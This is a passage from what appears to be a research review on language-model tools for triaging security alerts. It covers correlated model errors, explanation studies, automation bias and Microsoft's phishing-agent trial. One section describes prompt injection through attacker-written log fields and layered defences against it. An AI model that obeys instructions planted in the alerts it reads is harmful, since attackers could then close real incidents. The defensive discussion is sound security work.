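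The fixed rule used the same score and never adopted the false label. It compared the two leading candidates, chose the one with the higher score if that score was above 1, and otherwise left the case undecided. In the earlier version, with the same three detectors wrong throughout, this caution meant the rule was right in only 45% of cases, compared with 55% for Qwen. But Qwen also adopted the false label in 43% of cases, which in a SOC would be worse than leaving them undecided.

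Zhang later changed the prompt to state the check's result in words and made the model repeat it before giving a verdict. Qwen then got every test case right. This fix needs a new test, because Zhang designed it after seeing the failures. Still, a product can easily display "the check supports flood, not benign" next to the model's rationale, so a reviewer can see a contradiction without interpreting a ratio.

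The check was also unusually good, since it classified every test connection correctly on its own. Zhang tested weaker versions by mislabeling 5% to 30% of its known examples, which lowered its accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With the weakened check, the system did worse than a vote that included the check when no more than one detector was wrong, because a faulty check could overrule several correct tools. The system still did better than the vote when two or three detectors were wrong. A SOC therefore needs to know how accurate its independent check is before letting it overrule everything else.

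### How much agreement is worth

Zhang made the tools share an error on purpose, but models often share errors without interference. All five of Tsegai and colleagues' simpler setups missed the same 26 attacks. If the setups had made errors independently, all five would have missed about nine of the same attacks at most, given their individual miss rates. The setups all used the same model and search tools, and some attacks were probably harder to find than others.

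Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent information a group of models provides when they judge the same cases. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

One study tested ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, on picking the better of two responses. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. This figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

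Using models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than other models, so changing developers may help in some cases, but it is not a dependable safeguard.

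A majority vote among models can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best of them was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The same reason for caution applies in a SOC, though the exact figures may not, because these tests did not involve security alerts. If three tools read the same incomplete firewall log, a reviewer cannot learn from their agreement what the log left out. The reviewer learns more from a different kind of record, such as the laptop's own log or a ticket approving the transfer, than from a fourth tool that reads the same log.

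### Evidence that an attacker can influence

Attackers can influence some of the logs and code that a model reads. A finding may be grounded and still mislead, because the log accurately records an attacker's false statement. To confirm that a backup program was legitimate, for example, a reviewer should look for the IT department's installation record instead of relying on the program's description of itself.

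Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, propose separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those that a user supplies. Before a model reads user-supplied text, software would limit its length, neutralise special characters, and mark it as data. Their prototype links related events using only the provider's fields but does not yet include the other protections. The same separation would help reviewers if the interface showed who supplied the text behind each finding.

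Several layers of defence are safer than one. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) combine a fixed filter in the SIEM with model-based checks before and after the main model reads an alert. Their system reports blocked attempts to analysts, who can investigate the source. In a small test with 20 manipulated alerts, the fixed filter caught 3 and the model-based checks caught 18. Gazani and colleagues do not report how many ordinary alerts the checks blocked by mistake.

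Some pipelines let a model write programs to search the logs. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) recommends running these programs in an isolated environment and, for critical logs, having a person review them first. It also suggests generating a program more than once and comparing the results. This can expose inconsistent answers, but the model may make the same mistake each time.

No filter removes the risk completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what a system can do, and not only try to keep malicious text away from the model. The agency also wants a model to have no more privileges than the people or systems interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In alert triage, a developer could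 let the model recommend closing an alert but have the software block the closure until someone confirms the harmless explanation against a record the attacker could not have written.

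## Whether explanations improve decisions about alerts

Asking a person to confirm a harmless explanation protects a SOC only if people make better decisions when they see that explanation. The evidence from security is limited and mostly disappointing, and larger amounts of research in other fields have found only a small benefit. Most of this research tested feature contributions, like those SHAP produces, and few studies tested findings that a reviewer could look up in a log.

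### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares people who see a verdict and its explanation with people who see the same verdict alone. Comparing the first group with people who have no AI cannot isolate the explanation's effect, because a good verdict can improve decisions by itself.

Some of the verdicts must also be wrong. If a reviewer can only accept a verdict or replace it with the opposite one, and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

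reviewer's accuracy = *a* × (share of right verdicts accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong verdicts rejected)

Suppose an explanation simply makes reviewers more agreeable. They used to accept 70% of verdicts, and now they accept 85%, whether the verdict is right or wrong:

| AI's accuracy | Reviewers' accuracy before | Reviewers' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
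| 30% | 42% | 36% |

With the most accurate AI, the reviewers are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and they now accept 85% of the wrong ones, even though they appear to have improved by 12 points. Researchers can only notice this if they report the share of right verdicts accepted separately from the share of wrong verdicts accepted. With security alerts, they should also separate false "benign" verdicts from false "malicious" ones, because accepting a false "benign" means missing an attack.

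Researchers need to measure people's decisions as well as their opinions. In questionnaires like the one in *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool that adds context to intrusion alerts, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can trust the AI". More trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) showed that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well they made decisions with it.

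### Explanations in a working security team

Few researchers have put an explanation tool into analysts' everyday work and recorded what happened. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes one such study, by a team from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. It involved 11 analysts at a large organisation who took turns handling incidents. One of their tools was a classifier that labelled files as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a chart of the ten features that most influenced each label, calculated with a version of SHAP. They logged the analysts' clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

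The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation tool for 2 of the 9 events before the change and the new one for 2 of the 8 events after it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that the tool was little used and did not improve the accuracy of decisions. Their data support the first conclusion much better than the second. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right. They compared agreement only in the four events where someone had opened an explanation. The analysts agreed with the classifier in three of these, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain. The analysis left out the 2,817 alerts that the analysts did not promote, which would include any missed attacks. An explanation tool was available in both periods, so there was no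 period when analysts had only the label.

The analysts seldom used the chart, partly because it was in a separate program, inside a menu they had to expand, while the label appeared in the incident system where they did most of their work. Some analysts said they had not used the chart because they missed the one-day training. The researchers also came to think that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. An analyst has to decide whether a file is harmful, and the classifier was only one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other. Looking at the file itself was usually quicker than working out why one detector had labelled it as it did.

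The people who maintained the classifier were more interested, because finding its mistakes was part of their job. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three said the display lacked the model's confidence, the most important information after the label. This fits what happened with DeepAID, whose explanations were most useful for finding a fault in the detector's code.

The project also shows how weak evidence about trust can be. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier account by the same team, said the tools had increased trust when only one of the 11 analysts had answered the questionnaire. The 2022 paper still had only one response and dropped the claim.

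### Experiments with security practitioners

The largest recent experiment with people who know cybersecurity found no benefit from explanations. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 participants to decide, with help from an AI, whether to block internet domains that might be malicious. Each participant worked under only one condition, so experience with one display couldn't affect performance with another.

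Explanations did not improve performance. They did not increase perceived workload either, so extra effort does not obviously explain the result. Participants reported lower trust in the AI after using explanations. Their comments suggest they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and that seeing where the AI drew the line made some cases look more ambiguous.

Lower trust would be welcome if it made people reject more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones. Average performance cannot show whether this happened, because better decisions about wrong verdicts can cancel out worse decisions about right ones. The result does count against a common argument for explanations, that seeing an AI's reasons will make experts trust it more.

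Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports much better results. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts on a dashboard, four with each style of explanation:

- Confidence: bars and colours that showed how sure the AI was.
- Rationale: two or three sentences that gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion.
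- Counterfactual: a statement of what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.
- Hybrid: a confidence bar, with a rationale that the participant could open.

| Measure | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
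| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The difference between 65% and 82% is statistically significant. The comparison is relevant here because the confidence display is close to a label and a score, and the hybrid adds reasons to it. But no group saw a recommendation without an explanation, since even the confidence display let participants see how the score would change if the data were different.

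A bigger problem is that Rajhans does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were usually right, a display that simply made people agree with the AI more often would produce the same pattern, as in the invented example where accuracy rose from 66% to 78%. There was some sign of this, as participants sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, which led novices to rely on the AI too much.

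The trust score does not show whether explanations improved decisions. Rajhans calls it "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, not whether their trust matches the AI's accuracy. Rajhans also describes the changes of mind under the hybrid display as justified, although the paper's definition counts any change after reading the explanation.

The sample is small, with 96 decisions for each style, so the gap between the confidence and hybrid displays is about 16 decisions. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, enough to read an explanation but not to check much of it, whereas investigating a serious alert can take 10 to 20 minutes. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

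Two larger studies tested explanations in phishing warnings for ordinary users. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) describes PhishXplain, which uses a small language model to explain why a website looks malicious and marks the suspicious parts on a screenshot. In a study with 150 people, those who saw these warnings were more accurate than those who saw generic ones. This comparison is closer to a fair test than the one on Rajhans's dashboard.

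*Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) measured whether 750 people clicked on links after a warning. Counterfactual explanations had an advantage when the warning was a false alarm, and explanations based on the email's features had some advantage when the threat was real. But the baseline warnings also contained explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether including an explanation is better than including none.

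### What analysts ask for

Analysts say they want explanations. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC workers and interviewed 24. The analysts wanted to know why an alert had fired but had little interest in how the model worked. They asked for indicators such as a known malicious domain, a short summary and next steps. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions, and some said that long explanations slowed them down during triage.

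They also wanted context from their own organisation. One manager said that a confidence of 92% would mean more if the system showed which logs or past incidents it was based on. Others wanted related alerts combined into one account of an attack, because a single critical alert is often only part of an incident. Senior analysts who write reports wanted a record of which model produced an explanation, when, and with what settings.

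These requests are closer to the findings in a decomposed pipeline than to SHAP values, and they help explain why the analysts in the Sandia study ignored the charts. But they are preferences, and relying on them is risky because participants in the interviews were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One participant thought that extra information that was right only 60% of the time would still save time, because analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it. That could work if the errors followed a pattern and the analysts found out about them, but an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never learn of the mistake.

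Rastogi and colleagues used the interviews to draw a "Trust–Explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They coded statements for level of detail and level of trust, then averaged the results. The curve summarises what analysts said about trust, so the amount of detail that produces the most trust may not lead to the best decisions.

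The researchers also ran a short test of a display designed to meet these requests. Analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations or with explanations adapted to their role. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported mental workload fell by 18%. The researchers do not state how many analysts took part or how many verdicts were correct. They report that "trust accuracy" rose from 64% to 82%, but they define this as agreement between the analyst's trust and the model's confidence. An analyst who firmly trusted a confident but wrong verdict would score well on this measure.

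Even explanations that analysts want can take work to use. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations moved analysts' attention from the original signal to the explanation itself, which redistributed mental effort without removing it. The prospect of scrutiny also influenced when professionals overrode the AI, because they wanted a decision they could defend. An explanation can therefore help an analyst write the ticket even if it doesn't improve the verdict. An auditor reading that ticket could not easily tell whether the explanation had improved the verdict or only the write-up.

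### Larger experiments outside security

Researchers in other fields have run more and larger tests. In an influential 2021 paper, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were at judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

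Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies in a meta-analysis. Fair tests are rare, and only 27 of the 444 papers that Haag assessed in full met all the criteria. Haag excluded 101 papers because they did not measure how well people performed, and another 82 because they had no suitable control group.

To compare studies with different tasks, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

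effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation of people's accuracy

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means an improvement of 5 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

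If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, giving people an AI with explanations would improve their accuracy by about 5 points. Adding explanations to an AI they already had would improve their accuracy by about 1 point. A vendor that compared analysts using its AI and explanations with unaided analysts could report the 5-point gain and credit it to the explanations, even though most of it came from the AI's verdicts.

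Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on flaws such as unclear assignment of people to groups or the removal of many participants from the analysis. In the comparison with AI alone, the average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The effect in the low-risk studies is not statistically different from zero.

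The type of explanation did not clearly matter. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about the ranking in Rajhans's study, where counterfactuals did much better than confidence displays. Haag would have excluded that study because every participant used all four displays, and what people learn from one display can carry over to the next.

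In a more recent experiment on wrong advice, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI then gave its answer, and the participants could change theirs. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input so that it was right only half the time, which meant agreeing with it more often would not improve anyone's score.

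In one study, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so on balance the advice made their answers slightly worse.

Explanations seemed to reduce harmful switches in one way and increase them in another. Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer made more harmful switches. They also considered the AI more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. When the analysis held people's trust and sense of responsibility constant, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches.

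Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. Their experiment suggests how explanations might mislead people, but does not establish that the ones they tested did. They assigned the explanations at random, but measured participants' views on transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People who had already followed the AI may have given it higher ratings to be consistent. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people.

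### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. A study with two groups of 70 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5. Detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 with the same reliability would take about 1,900 people in each group. Roch and colleagues had 139 people, so they could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, which is another reason to doubt the 17-point gap on Rajhans's dashboard.

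The effect of an explanation also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is usually right and people tend to ignore it, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their results. The same explanation would not improve accuracy in the car experiment, where the AI was right half the time. In a SOC, an AI might be right about nearly all routine alerts but wrong about most attacks designed to look harmless. Explanations that encouraged analysts to agree with it would then improve their overall accuracy while making them miss more attacks.

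People also differ in what they already know. Analysts can open the file, query the logs or ask a colleague, so an explanation has to offer something better than those sources, and the Sandia team's charts did not. People who see a phishing warning in their browser usually have no such sources and may not know what a suspicious address looks like, so an explanation can teach them something. Similarly, some analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they thought step-by-step explanations would help newcomers more than themselves.

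Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the explanation's type. An explanation can fit a task by pointing to something the person can inspect. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for damage in chest X-rays. Both groups did clearly better when a heat map marked the part of the image behind the AI's verdict than when they saw the verdict alone. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge whether it is a lesion. PhishXplain also marked the suspicious parts of a page, where people could inspect them.

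A SHAP value cannot be checked this way. A car buyer can confirm the mileage but not how much it contributed to the estimate, just as an analyst in the laptop example can confirm the bytes sent but not the "+0.40" beside them. This could explain why feature contributions have helped people so little, although none of these studies isolated the effect of being able to check an explanation. Haag's comparison of explanation types does not test this either, because heat maps are also a form of feature attribution. An attribution on an X-ray points directly to the evidence, while one in a table of network statistics may point to a number that means little on its own.

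The findings from a decomposed pipeline could work more like the heat maps, since each finding can point to a log entry, but the existing experiments do not establish that they do. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same verdicts and confidence scores, and give only one group the findings and links to the records. Some of the "benign" verdicts would have to be wrong. The analysts would also need enough time to open the records, because a test that allowed only 20 seconds per alert would measure how persuasive the findings were.

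## How a plausible rationale leads reviewers to accept wrong verdicts

A persuasive finding is useful when the verdict is right, but it can lead an analyst to close the alert on a real attack when the verdict is wrong. The best evidence of this in security comes from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent, in which analysts missed far more attacks when the agent had wrongly labeled them benign and given a reason.

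### Automation bias

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of error that people can make when automation bias leads them to rely on an aid instead of looking for information themselves. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst blocks a legitimate supplier because a tool labelled its address malicious. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Accepting a false "benign" verdict has elements of both, since the analyst follows wrong advice and so misses an attack.

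Lyell and colleagues measured both errors with 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for nine invented patients in a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list included one dangerous prescription. The system gave no warnings for some patients, warned about the dangerous medicine for others, and for the rest missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

| Error | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
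|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check a drug reference, which they could open from the warning. Longer patient histories and interruptions made no significant difference. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. An analyst may therefore open the right log entry and still read it as support for a wrong verdict.

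Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

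Training may not be enough either. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct advice. Part of that gap may exist because the correct advice helped the other group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The strength of this bias also seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Language models can have a similar weakness. In tests by Liu and Gao, false assurances about code misled the models.

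### Why a reason can replace a check

An analyst needs a harmless explanation to close an alert. If the system gives only a label, the analyst has to look for that explanation, and the search may uncover the attack. If the system also gives a rationale, the analyst already has an explanation, so they may not investigate and may miss the attack.

Specific details in a rationale make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong verdict, because they can confirm the details and feel that they have tested the verdict. In one example from Microsoft's trial, the agent called an email benign because its sender's domain, branding and unsubscribe options fitted a professional newsletter. The agent also noted that the sender had not written before and that the domain's reputation was unknown, but dismissed both facts as insufficient. A reviewer could confirm the branding and the unsubscribe link in seconds,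 but a phishing email that copied the newsletter would have both too.

Suppose that 12% of reported emails are malicious, and that convincing branding appears in 80% of the malicious ones and 90% of the benign ones. After a reviewer confirms the branding, the probability that the email is malicious is:

(0.12 × 0.80) ÷ (0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11

The reviewer has confirmed a true finding, which lowers the probability of an attack by about one percentage point. To learn more, they would need to check something a phisher can't easily copy, such as where the link leads.

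Fluent wording could add to the effect, but there is little evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that confident language from generative models worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Some explanations may even help people resist wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

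Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30% of answers followed the diagnosis given with step-by-step reasoning, 31% followed the one given with little explanation, and 80% followed the top diagnosis in the ranked list. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were about equally long, so length does not explain the difference.

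GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which complicates the comparison. It was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning and on seven with the ranked list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that any detailed rationale makes people more gullible.

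### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees at large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most turn out to be benign. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent classifies each report and writes a short rationale. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it with 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the email's text, its links and any attachments. Bono, who works for Microsoft, assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

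- Control (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 analysts): the emails that the agent called malicious came first. The verdict appeared on the main screen and the rationale was in a text file among the email's other files.
- Blind (59 analysts): the emails came in the same kind of order as for the Aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

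The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for it. To make a false "benign" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached a rationale that suited a similar benign email. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 was given the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono made sure no detail in the borrowed rationale obviously contradicted the email, and made false "malicious" verdicts in a similar way.

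Each analyst's queue contained 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were correct for 23 of them (4 malicious and 19 benign), but it labelled one malicious email benign and one benign email malicious. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "benign" verdicts were correct, which was true of this queue. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a benign email, and the fastest and most accurate received up to $85.

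The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have given the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Correct "benign" | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
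| False "benign" | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The last row means that analysts who saw a false "benign" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while the Control group missed 17%. Each analyst judged only one such email, so these percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 points.

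False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, and notes that the Aware group spent 53% more time than the Control group on malicious emails. But the same rough calculation gives an interval from 13 points lower to 24 points higher, so false "malicious" verdicts could have had a sizeable effect that the trial was too small to detect.

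Analysts also had good reason to follow "benign" verdicts, because they knew 95% of them were correct. On the 20 emails the agent called benign, the Aware group was right about 84% of the time and the Control group about 66%. Trusting the agent made analysts more accurate on average but much worse at catching its mistakes.

### What the trial leaves open

The Aware group saw verdicts and had access to rationales at the same time, so this trial does not show how much the rationale contributed. Bono does not report how many analysts opened the text file. Some may have followed the label on the main screen without reading the rationale.

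The order of the emails also differed. Analysts in the Aware group saw the false "benign" verdict only after the five emails that the agent had flagged, by which time they may have been tired or have come to expect benign emails. The Control group could see the same attack anywhere in the queue. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, without the verdicts, so its results would show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report how many of these attacks that group missed.

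Bono estimates that analysts using the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. This estimate assumes that the agent closes every email it calls benign, as the product does, and that its verdicts are all correct, as they were on the original 93 emails. If 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct and it catches 80% of malicious emails, rates close to those Microsoft measured internally, the figure falls to 5.0. If, in addition, 20% of the reported emails are malicious, it falls to 3.1.

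Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold improvement to putting the flagged emails first and removing the rest from the queue, and 17% to the verdicts and rationales. A SOC could therefore get most of the agent's benefit without showing analysts any rationale.

Microsoft's marketing has presented the speed figure as a gain in detection. In *Security Copilot in Defender*, a post on a company blog, cristinadagamah (2026) wrote that the agent identifies "6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The Control group found 79% of the malicious emails, so even a perfect agent could have found only about 1.3 times as many.

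### Should people review the emails that the agent clears?

Bono argues that analysts should not review the agent's "benign" verdicts. Analysts usually agree with these verdicts, so in Bono's view the reviews add little protection and waste time that analysts could spend on flagged emails.

Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Bono's sample. If the agent catches 80% of the malicious emails and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, it flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious. It clears the other 880, of which 24 are malicious. The table applies the trial's error rates and times to the 880 cleared emails:

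| What happens to the cleared emails | Attacks missed (of 24) | Benign emails called malicious (of 856) | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review them unaided | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |
| Analysts review them with the verdict and rationale | 11 | 120 | 27 hours |
| The agent closes them automatically | 24 | 0 | None |

The Control group spent 2.4 minutes per benign email and 1.9 per malicious one, while the Aware group spent 1.8 per benign email and 2.8 per malicious one. Bono labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for a 25-email queue only if they are minutes.

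Even analysts who saw the verdict and rationale would catch 13 of the 24 attacks that automatic closure would miss, which is hard to call a minimal benefit. The time and false alarms that review adds are a better argument for automatic closure. Unaided analysts would spend about an hour and three quarters on the cleared emails for each attack they caught, and would raise 15 false alarms. Analysts reviewing the 120 flagged emails would catch about 84 attacks in a little over five hours, or one every four minutes, so any SOC with limited time should review the flagged emails first.

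Whether a SOC should keep reviewing the cleared emails depends on how much a missed attack costs. If it does, hiding the agent's verdict seems better on these figures. Unaided review would catch seven more attacks than aided review, but would take eight more hours and produce 180 more false alarms. A SOC that cannot spare 35 hours could review a sample.

The example assumes that the trial's error rates would hold in ordinary work, but they may not. Attacks made up 1 in 20 of the emails with "benign" verdicts in the trial but only about 1 in 37 in the example, and analysts who rarely find anything may look less carefully. The agent had also judged the original emails correctly before Bono reversed its verdicts. Emails that fool the agent may be harder for people too, in which case unaided analysts would miss more than four. The miss rate with the agent's help could also differ, because a rationale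 written for the email itself might be more convincing than a borrowed one.

Bono also concludes that automatic closure does not reduce protection. If the agent made errors at the assumed rate, analysts and agent together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the Control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a difference of four points and finds it not statistically significant. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that protection is equal, and four points is outside the three-point margin that Bono had suggested as an example of acceptable performance.

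Microsoft has extended the agent beyond phishing to some cloud and identity alerts in a preview version. The agent marks alerts it judges false as resolved and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. The trial provides no evidence about how well people or the agent judge the new alerts, which include possible backdoors and stolen accounts.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a simulation. The SOC contained 32 of 73 attack cases when a simulated person reviewed every alert, which took 76 reviews a day. It contained 17 when the system acted automatically on confident "malicious" verdicts and closed "benign" ones, which left 6 reviews a day.

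### Rejecting correct verdicts

Reviewers can also miss attacks by trusting the agent too little. The Aware group rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, analysts in the example would dismiss about 12 of the 96 attacks the agent flagged. This is slightly more than the 11 they would miss by accepting its false "benign" verdicts. Without the agent's verdicts, they would have missed about 17 of the same 96.

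The Aware group also rejected 14% of the correct "benign" verdicts, which accounts for the 120 false alarms in the table. Simply telling analysts to be more sceptical might therefore help them catch more of the agent's mistakes, but it could also lead them to reject more of its correct verdicts, which are far more common.

### Early experience and confident wording

Whether analysts trust a tool too much or too little may depend on how it performs when they first use it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people triage a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some participants gradually accepted its recommendations faster and with less checking, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others saw a misleading recommendation early and kept checking and overriding the tool, even after it became more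 accurate. Both habits tended to last, though serious failures changed people's minds more readily than gradual improvements did.

Participants also accepted recommendations more often when the tool phrased them assertively than when it hedged, even if they had been sceptical before. Some gave the tool's tone as a reason for agreeing. Participants seemed to move towards automatic acceptance faster after a run of high-confidence recommendations, and more slowly when the confidence varied more.

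Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part, how often participants accepted each kind of wording, or any statistical tests, so readers have little basis for judging how strong these effects are. Some of the participants were also not SOC analysts.

Their comparison of people who met an early error with people who did not is also hard to interpret, because they write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for all of them. Perhaps only some participants noticed the error. If so, those who did may have been more sceptical from the start, and the error need not have caused their later resistance.

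The mammogram experiment is consistent with the idea that early success builds trust, since the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct and the wrong ones came later. But no group saw mistakes from the beginning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect. The claims about early success and wording both need a proper test, which would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups the same alerts and number of errors, with the errors early for one group and late for the other. They could test wording separately by giving identical verdicts in assertive or cautious language.

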